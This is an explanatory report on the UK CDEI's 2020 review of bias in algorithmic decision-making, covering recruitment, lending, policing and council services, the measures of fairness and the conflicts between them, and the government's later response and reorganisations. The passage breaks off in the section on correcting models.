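# The CDEI's 2020 Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making

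## What the review was asked, how it worked and what it meant by bias

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's (CDEI) *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* is a report to the UK government about fairness in decisions that involve algorithms, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a visit from a social worker. The CDEI published it on 27 November 2020, with 17 recommendations for government and regulators. The review studied four sectors: recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It defined "algorithmic decision-making" as any process in which an algorithm makes a decision or meaningfully assists the person who makes it. In most of the decisions it studied, the algorithm assisted a person.

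### The CDEI and its commission

The government set up the CDEI in 2018 as a small expert committee to advise it on data-driven technology. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019) that it had £2.5 million for the coming year, sat inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and could only advise. Ministers planned to establish it in law. Taylor thought that proper but doubted it would change much in practice, since the board meant to act independently anyway. He agreed that he would call out a government that ignored a recommendation.

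Before the CDEI had terms of reference, the Commons committee report *Algorithms in decision-making* warned that algorithms were moving into areas where the organisations applying them might benefit and the people subject to them might not. In the October 2018 Budget, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Budget 2018 investing in a rapidly evolving digital landscape* (2018), the Chancellor asked the CDEI to examine two subjects: how data shapes what individuals see online, and the potential for bias in decisions made using algorithms. Each became a review. In March 2019, the UK government's *Investigation launched into potential for bias in algorithmic decision-making in society* named the four sectors the bias review would cover, though the first was then "crime and justice" and was later narrowed to policing. Taylor had expected the work to take twelve months, but COVID-19 delayed it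 and it took about twenty.

The CDEI no longer exists. In February 2024 the UK government (2024) renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, by then a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The word "ethics" went from the title, although the remit stayed the same, according to the minister Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. DSIT then broke the unit up in January 2025. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) lists where the pieces went:

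- work on algorithmic transparency and the public sector's use of AI went to the Government Digital Service;
- work on AI assurance (testing, audit and similar services that give others evidence about how an AI system behaves) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit;
- the team that studied public attitudes went to Digital Inclusion.

Eighteen months later DSIT disappeared. The Government Digital Service moved to DCMS, while AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*, fact sheet, July 2026). An organisation chart from DCMS (2026) also shows a digital inclusion team there, so part of the CDEI's old work has returned to the department where it started. The home of the assurance work was less clear that summer. Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, was still waiting for confirmation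 of where a new government-backed consortium on AI assurance would sit. These changes matter for the review because the CDEI had asked the government to decide who would track progress on bias across sectors, and had offered itself as one candidate.

### Scope and evidence

The review covered only significant decisions about individuals, meaning those with a considerable effect on someone's life. This excluded online targeting, where each choice of advert is a tiny decision but bias across millions of them can still do harm. The CDEI had dealt with that in its other review. Facial recognition was also outside the core scope, and the CDEI admitted that these two omissions covered some of the most prominent worries of the time. The review set aside forms of unfairness other than bias, such as arbitrary or unreasonable decisions.

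The review chose its four sectors as a sample from the public and private sectors, not as the ones with the worst bias. All four involved large numbers of decisions with serious consequences, and in each there was growing interest in algorithms and evidence of bias from before algorithms were used.

The evidence came from several places, and the kinds differ a good deal in what they can establish.

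| Evidence | Who supplied it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of academic and policy literature | A team under Michael Rovatsos, University of Edinburgh | What researchers had already established about how bias arises |
| Open call for evidence | Academics, civil society, industry, public bodies | The range of concerns, but not how common each one is, since respondents selected themselves |
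| Semi-structured interviews | Finance and recruitment companies that build or use the tools | How firms say they test for bias, but not whether their tests work |
| Research on data analytics in policing | Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank | Practice and risks in England and Wales only |
| Technical study of bias mitigation | Faculty, an AI company | What a correction does to a model, but not whether an organisation may lawfully use it |
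| Online experiment on personal banking | Behavioural Insights Team | How people judge a bank's use of data, but not how banks treat them |
| Representative polling | Deltapoll | What the public knows and accepts |

The CDEI also met regulators, campaigners and government departments. No part of the review audited a working British system by comparing its decisions across groups. The review is therefore strong on how bias can arise and what organisations find difficult, but much weaker on how much bias there was in the UK in 2020. In many of its recommendations, the CDEI asks others to measure that bias.

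### Public opinion and the 2020 exam results

Deltapoll happened to conduct its surveys before and after a national row about an algorithm. COVID-19 had led governments across the UK to cancel the summer's school exams. All four nations tried instead to combine teachers' assessments with a statistical adjustment meant to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. When results came out in August, critics called the method biased and unfair to individual pupils, and the governments changed course.

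The share of people who knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions about them rose from 57% before August to 62% by October. Among those who knew, the share who objected in principle rose from 19% to 23%. If both of these last figures cover only people who knew, as the CDEI's wording suggests, objectors rose from about 11% of everyone to about 14%. The CDEI saw no step change in attitudes, and that seems right. But the question was a gentle one, because it was about a "fair and accurate" algorithm, and people in August had been arguing about whether the algorithm was fair and accurate.

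Awareness also varied by sector. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *An overview of the CDEI's review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) reports that, among people who knew about algorithmic decisions, more than half knew of their use in financial services and about three in ten knew of their use in local government. Support for organisations using personal data to tackle bias in recruitment exceeded opposition by 59 percentage points each for data on age and ethnicity, and by 39 for data on sex.

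By the autumn of 2020, the exam row had also given Taylor a conflict of interest. He chaired both the CDEI and Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, so any passage on the exams would bear on Ofqual's conduct. When MPs had asked him in 2019 whether he could manage both jobs, the answer was about days per week. He stepped away from changes to the final text after August, by which time most of the work was complete. The CDEI covered the exams in a short case study and did not assess what Ofqual had done.

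### Bias, discrimination and fairness

That case study names five kinds of fairness that people wanted from the grades. They wanted this year's pupils to do about as well as last year's, and pupils with strict teachers to do no worse than pupils with generous ones. They also wanted no wider gaps by sex or race, no penalty for social class, and a grade for each pupil that reflected his or her own work. A method that keeps national results close to last year's can easily give a pupil a grade that doesn't reflect their work, because the national spread of grades contains no information about any particular child.

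In statistics, bias is a systematic skew that makes results wrong on average in one direction. The CDEI used the word more narrowly, for a skew that is also unfair. Discrimination is narrower still. It is a legal term from the Equality Act 2010, which protects nine characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership.

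Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A model that marks applicants down for being women is a clear example. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Algorithms make indirect discrimination much easier to commit by accident because they are good at finding proxies, which are data that correlate with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. Postcode is the usual example, since where people live correlates with race. Using the same variable can be lawful in one case and unlawful in another, because an insurer may have a good reason to price by postcode while another organisation may have no good reason to use it. The CDEI added that if models learn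 to infer race or sex from proxies with near certainty, some cases might arguably count as direct discrimination.

The Act does not cover every kind of unfairness. People can lose out systematically because of accent, hairstyle, education or social background, none of which the law protects as such. The review raises the disturbing possibility that many employers in an industry could buy the same screening software, and that it could reject a certain sort of applicant for reasons unrelated to the job. Those applicants could be shut out of most jobs in the field, rather than the single job that one prejudiced manager could deny them, and the Act offers no obvious remedy.

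All of this depends on fairness, which comes in two broad kinds. Procedural fairness concerns how an organisation reaches a decision: whether it applies the same criteria to everyone, and whether people can understand and challenge the result. Outcome fairness concerns how average results for different groups compare with some expected baseline. A fair procedure can produce outcomes that look unfair, and outcome fairness has several mathematical definitions that cannot all hold at once. Someone who builds a model has to choose a definition, even though human decision-makers can leave theirs vague.

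### How bias gets in

Algorithmic bias is older than machine learning. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because the computer program that helped it choose interviewees was biased against women and people with non-European names. Newer systems have more places where bias can enter. A bank, for example, might gather old loan applications, its staff's decisions on them and records of who repaid. Software then builds a model by finding patterns in this data, without anyone writing out the rules. The bank uses the model to decide on new applications or to advise staff, and may later add the new cases to the data. The CDEI identified four ways bias can enter this process.

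Historical data contains past prejudice and inequality. If a firm's workforce is mostly male, a model built on its staff data may favour men, whatever caused the imbalance. Criminal records have a subtler flaw, because they depend partly on who gets arrested. A model that uses them to predict reoffending may instead be predicting who will be caught.

**Data selection.** The data may cover some groups poorly, which makes the model less accurate for them. The CDEI gave this as the main cause of the widely reported errors that some facial recognition systems make across ethnic groups.

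A system's design can introduce bias through the goal its developers set. Some systems for placing job adverts are designed to get the most engagement for a given cost. Women are more expensive to advertise to, so these systems show the adverts to men more often.

Bias can enter when people use a model's output. An employee who may overrule the model can reintroduce their own prejudices by trusting the score for some applicants and doubting it for others. This is awkward because human review is the standard safeguard, and data protection law usually requires it for significant decisions.

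Feedback loops can then make any of these worse. Two districts may have the same amount of crime, but one has more recorded arrests because police used to patrol it more. A model trained on arrest records rates that district as riskier, so the force sends more officers there, and they make more arrests. The next version of the model is trained on those arrests too, and the gap grows although crime in the two districts has not changed.

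The CDEI found clear evidence that algorithmic bias occurs, but far less clear evidence on whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than the people they replace. So it argued that the whole decision process should be judged, including the staff, the appeals and the exceptions, and that the standard of fairness should be the same whether a person or an algorithm decides.

Algorithms can be easier to test for bias than people. One can run the same application through a model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results, which is not possible with a loan officer. But algorithms repeat a mistake across very large populations, and they can obscure who is responsible for it. An organisation will also struggle to show that an algorithm is an improvement if it never monitored its old human process, and the CDEI noted that efforts to reduce bias had often gone unmeasured.

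### The government's reply

The government had committed to responding publicly, and on 5 July 2021 it published a thank-you letter with attachments. The UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), which Oliver Dowden signed on 1 July, praised Taylor's leadership and welcomed progress on "a number of" the areas the review had identified. The substance of the response is in the UK government's *Appendix A* (2021), titled "Update on algorithmic bias".

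The update describes work in progress under four themes: guidance for local authorities, fair innovation, the regulatory environment, and transparency in the public sector. It does not accept or reject the 17 recommendations one by one, so readers have to match the activities to the proposals themselves. On the proposed duty to publish information about algorithms, it promises a pilot but leaves open whether publication would ever be compulsory. It does not respond to the recommendation that the Home Office sort out responsibilities in policing, or to the one about opening the Office for National Statistics' secure research service to more organisations.

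Dowden promised further developments "in due course", but no fuller response appears to have followed. In mid-2026, the review's page on the government website, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI publishes review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, still carried the commitment to respond and linked to no response. Ministers did answer particular questions in Parliament. In autumn 2021, for example, the government said it had no plans to amend the Equality Act, a change the review had suggested might be needed (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics equality*, 2021).

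## Four sectors: hiring, lending, policing and council services

The first four of the review's 17 recommendations are for particular sectors. Two are for recruitment, one is for policing, one is for local government, and none are for financial services. By 2020 the banks' regulator was already studying their algorithms, and recruiters routinely collected data on applicants' backgrounds. Police forces and councils had very little guidance written for them, although people cannot go elsewhere when the state makes the decision.

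### Recruitment

Human recruiters do not set a high standard of fairness. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation cited British research which found that candidates from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60% more applications than white candidates to get a positive reply, a gap that had barely narrowed in decades. Employers had hundreds or thousands of applications to read, and many bought software to screen CVs, score games and video interviews, or rank applicants.

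Hiring software often learns from data on a firm's existing staff. Amazon built a system this way and abandoned it during development, after tests comparing women's and men's scores showed that it consistently rated women's CVs lower. In another company's model, being named Jared was a key predictor of a successful applicant. Deleting applicants' sex from the data does not remove proxies for it. An employer can easily notice and delete a first name, but a hobby or career break that correlates with sex is much harder to spot.

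Most of the vendors the CDEI interviewed said they ran checks of this kind, but only some had the results independently validated. No British guidance explained how equality law applied to hiring algorithms, so many vendors used the "four-fifths rule", a test from the United States. It compares the share of each group that passes a stage of recruitment. If 50% of men and 40% of women pass, the ratio is 0.8, which is just acceptable. If the ratio is lower, the process may count as discriminatory.

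Passing this test doesn't establish that an employer has complied with UK law, because the Equality Act sets no numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. A gap between selection rates of 50% and 41% among thousands of applicants could well count as a disadvantage, and a larger gap could be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for it.

The ratio can also hide a badly treated group. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and 50 people from each of the first three groups pass but only 32 Black women do. Women as a whole pass at 41% against 50% for men, a ratio of 0.82, and the ratio of Black to white applicants is the same. The tool passes both tests, although Black women succeed at less than two-thirds the rate of every other group. The CDEI therefore advised employers to check combinations of characteristics. For disabled applicants,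 an employer may have to make individual adjustments whatever the averages are, such as changing a video interview for someone with a speech impediment.

Recommendation 1 asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law, to update its recruitment guidance to cover algorithms. Recommendation 2 concerned employers that let software reject applicants with no person involved. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told them to inform applicants, give them a simple way to ask for human intervention and check the system regularly. The CDEI found that employers rarely did all this and were least likely to offer human intervention. It was unclear how a firm sifting many thousands of applicants could follow the guidance. The CDEI asked the ICO to find out why firms were not applying it consistently.

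The UK government's July 2021 update reported that the EHRC was writing guidance on AI for public authorities and for private organisations that carry out public functions, which would not help an ordinary private employer. DSIT, the CDEI's parent department, published a guide to responsible AI in recruitment in March 2024, but it was voluntary. That November the ICO published the results of its audits of suppliers of AI hiring tools, with almost 300 recommendations. Some of the faults it found were much cruder than the hidden proxies that worried the CDEI. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed sex and ethnicity from candidates' names.

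Parliament then changed the law behind Recommendation 2. Previously, an employer could make a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement only if the applicant explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary or another law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted this restriction for most data from February 2026, but kept tight limits on using sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Applicants are now protected against automatic rejection mainly by safeguards that recruiters were neglecting in 2020. Employers must still tell applicants about an automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

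### Financial services

Most banks in 2020 used logistic regression to score credit applications. The method multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or missed payments, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank can read the weights and tell a rejected applicant what counted against them. Banks told the CDEI that random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, predicted more accurately but were too large and complex to explain well.

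An explainable model can still be unfair. A bank may know how much weight its model gives to postcode but not whether this disadvantages Black applicants, because it does not know which applicants are Black. One major bank held its customers' sex, age and postcode, so it could test for bias by sex and age but not directly by ethnicity, and many firms held less data than this.

The same problem arose in a US dispute about the Apple Card. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it could not discriminate by sex because it did not consider it. But a lender that does not consider sex can still discriminate through other data that act as a proxy for it. New York's financial regulator had to examine the lending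 data to check, and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

The Review made no recommendation specific to finance, probably for two reasons. First, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was clearly the lead regulator and was already working on machine learning with the Bank of England. In their joint survey, 75% of firms did not consider regulation an unjustified barrier to using machine learning. Second, the main gap, missing demographic data, also affected other sectors, so the CDEI addressed it in a recommendation for all of them. This division of work was sensible, although firms' satisfaction with their regulator is weak evidence that their customers are safe.

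The CDEI also wanted to know what the public would accept. The Behavioural Insights Team measured this in an experiment with real money, reported in *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020). In August 2019 the team asked 760 people to play bank executives and choose between two banks. Bank A judged loan applicants on facts such as salary, employment and debt, and paid the player £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and more personal information, and paid £6.50.

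The team then showed 1,828 other people, the "spectators", a pair of players who had chosen differently. Each spectator could move money from one player to the other at no personal cost, and the team paid out on one in five of these decisions. The team assumed that spectators who took more money from the Bank B player thought Bank B was more unfair. Some spectators read only the neutral description of Bank B. Others also read that its data might link to sex or ethnicity, or come from social media, and that the bank might therefore offer different groups different amounts of credit.

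| Description of Bank B | Average moved to the Bank A player | Share of spectators who moved more than 75p | Average if told to assume Bank B is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | 17.5% | −4p |
| Data may link to sex | 62p | 31.8% | 44p |
| Data may link to ethnicity | 63p | 33.5% | 46p |
| Social media data | 76p | 33.8% | 49p |

The CDEI summed this up by saying that people moved twice as much money away from banks that used proxy or social media data. The doubling is accurate, but its cause is less certain. All four versions of Bank B used an algorithm, so the doubling does not measure dislike of algorithms. The added text mentioned both the data and the unequal credit, so spectators may have been punishing the inequality. Even the 28p is ambiguous, because moving 75p makes the two players' pay equal, and almost a fifth of the neutral group moved exactly that amount.

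Two of the CDEI's other claims go beyond the results. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (2020) reported that the people most at risk of discrimination felt most strongly about proxies, and the review repeated this claim. Women took more than men from the bank whose data might link to sex, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison by ethnicity could only have detected a difference of more than 100p. The review also reported that people were less concerned about social media data than about data linked to sex or ethnicity. Spectators moved the most money in the social media group, though the differences between those three groups were not significant either.

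In the last column, where spectators imagined that Bank B was more accurate, the average penalty disappeared in the neutral group but mostly remained in the other three. Greater accuracy seems to reduce a vague suspicion of algorithms more than it reduces an objection to unequal treatment. These answers were hypothetical, though, and no money depended on them.

Later research gives some support to the CDEI's hunch about people at risk. Using one study of existing data and four experiments, Sarial-Abi (2026) found in *Like Human, Like Algorithm* that members of protected groups react worse when an algorithm appears to sort people into social categories as a human would.

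It is still unclear how much bias there is in British lending. Experts who spoke to the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which advises the FCA, widely assumed that firms' use of data and algorithms was harming some protected groups, but their assumption does not show how much bias there is. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) instead tested how different kinds of explanation affect people's judgement and understanding of credit decisions made with AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach to AI, and asked the FCA for practical guidance on consumer protection by the end of the year.

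### Policing

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was one of the first machine-learning models that a British police force used in real cases. It rated people in custody as high, moderate or low risk of offending over the next two years. People rated moderate, but not those rated high, could join Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it.

*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes how Durham Constabulary's HART model worked. Statisticians at Cambridge built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 predictors, mostly about criminal history, and over 4.2 million decision points. Even if the force had published all of these, almost nobody would have been able to follow them. When tested on nearly 15,000 custody events from 2013 that had not been used to build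 it, the model was right 62.8% of the time. It did worse on the most important cases, identifying only 52.7% of the people whose actual outcome was high risk.

In a later two-year pilot comparing HART with custody officers, the model was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2% (Thompson 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). The campaign group Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, likened HART's figure to flipping a coin. This is a little unfair, since there were three categories and a random guess would be right a third of the time. But if most people fell into one category, always guessing it could do about as well as HART.

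Fair Trials had a better objection, to the postcode profiles Durham bought from the credit company Experian, which had labels such as "Asian Heritage" and described the low-paid jobs that people in the group supposedly did. The small force rated 12,200 people with HART between 2016 and 2021. It then stopped without a court or regulator having to intervene, saying that constantly refining the model to satisfy ethical and legal oversight took too many resources.

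London's Gangs Matrix was simpler and much more controversial. The Metropolitan Police scored suspected gang members on their record of violence and weapons offences and on police intelligence, then graded each person red, amber or green. Officers could list someone only if they had reliable intelligence from more than one source that the person belonged to a gang. Amnesty International objected in 2018 that the list contained a disproportionate number of Black boys and young men, and that people stayed on it without good evidence. The ICO found that the force had broken data protection law.

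The Metropolitan Police defended the matrix with an analysis of 7,000 people. Their offences rose before the force listed them, fell sharply once they were on the list, and kept falling, more gradually, after they came off it. The force inferred that the matrix reduced violence. But officers tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, and some decline is likely after a peak whatever the police do. Without a comparison group, the analysis cannot show how much of the fall, if any, was due to the matrix.

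Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reports that in 2022, days before a hearing in a legal challenge to the matrix, the force agreed to redesign it and had already removed more than 1,100 people. According to Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024), the force also conceded that the matrix was unlawful. It closed the matrix on 13 February 2024 and replaced it with a Violence Harm Assessment.

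The critics Ffrench and Whitfield accept that the new tool is more systematic, puts a time limit on listings and keeps the information within the force. But 67% of the people listed in May 2024 were Black, and Ffrench and Whitfield say the force could not explain why. That percentage alone does not prove bias, because it would have to be compared with the racial makeup of people who commit serious violence. The force's records are a poor guide to that makeup if they reflect where officers have chosen to look.

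The CDEI found no evidence in 2020 that British police algorithms were racially biased, but it called for the bias in police data to be measured. RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, which the CDEI had commissioned, found widespread concern among police about the lack of any official national guidance. One senior officer called the situation "a patchwork quilt". Every force had an ethics committee, but few had the resources to examine digital projects. In Recommendation 3, the CDEI therefore asked the Home Office to define who was responsible for data analytics in policing, and to give national bodies the expertise and power to set standards.

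Police forces now have national guidance on AI. The National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant in 2023 with principles such as transparency and explainability, and a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) cites it alongside a more detailed playbook. Powers to enforce standards have been slower to develop. The UK government's January 2026 white paper on police reform used the officer's earlier phrase, "patchwork quilt", for forces' data systems, and proposed mandatory national data standards and a national centre for AI.

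The centre, PoliceAI, opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million in funding over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* promises independent tests of models for accuracy and bias, and a public register of tools. Statewatch's *England and Wales* objects that the register will be neither compulsory nor complete.

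PoliceAI is beginning with digital evidence, CCTV and the transcription of calls, which are very different from risk-scoring tools such as HART. A study in Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) counted seventy AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) confirms that chief officers have led most AI work so far and paid for it from their own budgets. Recommendation 3 has its national body, but chief constables remain operationally independent and still decide whether to buy risk-scoring tools.

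### Local government

Bristol City Council built its own system for finding families at risk. The government's Troubled Families programme paid councils that identified and supported such families, and Bristol responded by combining 35 datasets in what it called an Integrated Analytical Hub. The datasets included information on school attendance, crime, children's care, domestic abuse, and adults' involvement in alcohol and drug programmes. The council used them to build predictive models and offered help to the families with the highest predicted risk. Building the hub in-house gave Bristol more control over the data and a better understanding of it, but many councils cannot afford the staff to do this and buy software instead.

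Nobody knew how many councils used such tools, and councils did not agree on what to call them. *The Guardian* found that at least 140 of 408 councils had contracts for software to detect benefit fraud, identify children at risk or allocate school places. When the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University sent out freedom of information requests, a fifth were delayed or went unanswered.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was more worried about the data. Councils hold more information on people who use their services heavily, so the data given to a model may contain more signs of risk for a poor family than for a richer one with the same problems. Old computer systems also contain errors that data scientists often cannot correct when they draw on several departments' records. A model can also be wrong about a small group with little effect on its overall accuracy. If a council has records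 on 10,000 families and only 50 belong to a particular minority, being wrong about all 50 would lower accuracy by just half a percentage point. In child protection, a mistake can mean that social workers visit a family that does not need them or that a child is left in danger.

Acting on a prediction costs money, even when the prediction is correct. Councils had lost £16 billion of funding over a decade, and many hoped that early help would save money later. But a model that finds more families in need creates more work now, and some councils decided against new tools because they could not afford to follow up the results. There was also a fear that staff would be blamed if they left a warning unanswered and a case later went wrong. The CDEI told councils that many of them would do better to fix their basic data first.

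In Recommendation 4, the CDEI asked the government to produce national guidance on how councils should buy or build algorithms for significant decisions about people, and to consider how to monitor whether councils followed it. The CDEI wanted the guidance to cover housing, adult social care, education and public health as well as children's services. The UK government responded in 2021 that the Department for Education had commissioned the CDEI to write guidance on data analytics in children's social care, and that councils would test a draft that autumn. The response did not mention the other services or any monitoring. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 is broader, but it is mainly for civil servants and does not deal specifically with councils' decisions about families.

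## Measuring, correcting and auditing bias under existing law

Recommendations 5 to 15 apply to every sector. Most of them deal with a problem that lenders, councils and recruiters shared in 2020. An organisation has to know the race, sex or disability of the people it makes decisions about to find out whether those decisions are biased, but many organisations had concluded that it was fairer, or legally safer, not to have this information.

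### The 1988 medical school case

The medical school that the Commission for Racial Equality found guilty in 1988 was St George's in London. A member of staff had written a program to reduce the work of choosing interviewees and make the choices more consistent. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the programmer studied the selection panel's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with the panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

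The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Leaving race off the form made the discrimination harder to detect and did not protect anyone from it. Nobody knew how many people from ethnic minorities had applied to St George's, so it was impossible to tell whether the share of students with non-European names, 12%, was high or low. St George's looked fair compared with Westminster Medical School, where the figure was 5%. The Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the form.

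The bias came to light because two senior lecturers reported the program in 1986. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought the panel's own bias would probably never have been proved without the program. The program was crude in that somebody had written it to infer applicants' race, whereas a machine-learning model can find proxies for race without being programmed to.

### What data protection law permits

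Data protection law allows organisations to test for bias by ethnicity or disability, although several told the CDEI that it stopped them from doing so. The law sets extra conditions for using "special category" data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. One condition lets an organisation use such data when it needs to check whether groups have equal opportunity or treatment.

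The condition does not cover decisions about individuals, or uses that cause someone substantial damage or distress. A bank could therefore rely on it to keep customers' ethnicity in a separate file and compare approval rates every month, but not to put ethnicity into the model that approves loans.

Firms had other reasons for not collecting the data. Some insurers feared that customers would think their answers affected the premium. Organisations also worried that the data would prove they had been discriminating for years. That fear is understandable, but it is a poor reason for not checking. When only a few customers share a characteristic, even a table of averages can reveal who they are.

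The CDEI suggested two ways round these problems. A trusted third party could hold the sensitive data and test companies' algorithms without passing the data on. Or an organisation could infer ethnicity from names and postcodes, purely for monitoring. St George's program had done something close to this, and the CDEI warned that such inferences could be inaccurate and damage trust. The courts service in England and Wales was already trying a similar approach, linking government records and drawing inferences from them to find out whether its move to online justice affected groups differently.

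### Four measures of fairness

Once it has the data, an organisation must decide what to compare. The AI company Faculty, which did the review's technical study, found four measures the most practical for developers. For a bank lending to men and women, they are:

- **Demographic parity:** the bank approves the same share of men and women.
- **Conditional demographic parity:** the bank approves the same share of men and women who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income.
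- **Equalised odds:** the bank approves the same share of men and women who would repay, and the same share of men and women who would not.
- **Calibration:** a score means the same thing for both sexes. If the bank gives some men and some women an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% of each group repay.

Men earn more than women on average in the UK, so a bank that lends more readily to people with higher incomes can't satisfy both of the first two. To see the other conflicts, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan. The bank approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their sex.

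| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 200 | 400 |
| Repayers approved | 720 | 540 |
| Non-repayers approved | 40 | 80 |
| All approved | 760 (76%) | 620 (62%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 87.1% |

Equalised odds holds exactly. A woman who would repay has the same chance of a loan as a man who would repay. But the bank approves 76% of men and only 62% of women, so it fails demographic parity. To match the men's rate, it would have to approve 760 women. Only 600 would repay, so it would have to lend to at least 160 who would not. It would then be approving at least 40% of the women who would not repay, compared with 20% of the men who would not, so equalised odds would no longer hold.

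The last row of the table is the yes/no counterpart of calibration, which statisticians call predictive parity. It asks whether approval is an equally reliable sign for both groups, and here it is not. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how this measure constrains the others. If *p* is the share of a group who would repay and *v* is the share of its approved applicants who do repay, then:

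share of non-repayers approved = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × share of repayers approved

For men, this gives 4 × 1/18 × 0.9 = 20%. If *v* is also to be 94.7% for women, and the bank still approves 90% of women who would repay, the result must be 1.5 × 1/18 × 0.9 = 7.5%. The bank could then approve only 30 of the 400 women who would not repay, instead of 80, so its error rates would differ between men and women.

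Chouldechova points out that scores can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. A bank's scores may mean the same for both sexes even if approved men have higher scores on average than approved women. The gap between 94.7% and 87.1% therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups for people who would not. All three can hold only if the two groups repay at the same rate or the bank can predict perfectly who will repay. Meeting the conditions only approximately barely helps, because the repayment rates must then be nearly equal or the predictions nearly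 perfect. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so going back to human loan officers would not avoid the problem.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants there with whether they reoffended over the next two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, the program had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

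COMPAS's maker, equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. It preferred predictive parity, and COMPAS did fairly well on that measure even in ProPublica's own figures. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova put the overall reoffending rates in the data at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When the rates differ that much, a score with roughly equal predictive values for both groups will unavoidably have unequal error rates.

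Some of these numbers are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This inflated the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

Each side was right about the measure it had chosen. But calibrated scores don't help a defendant who would not have reoffended and is kept in jail because of a high score. Chouldechova showed that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. The argument is weaker where a high score brings extra help. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation added that none of these measures accounts for unequal policing, and ProPublica had counted new arrests as reoffending.

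### Correcting a model

Developers can try to reduce bias at three points. Before training, they can change the data, for example by adding cases from an underrepresented group. During training, they can add a fairness measure to the model's objective, so that a lending model is trained both to predict repayment well and to keep the gap in approvals between groups small. After training, they can adjust the model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself.

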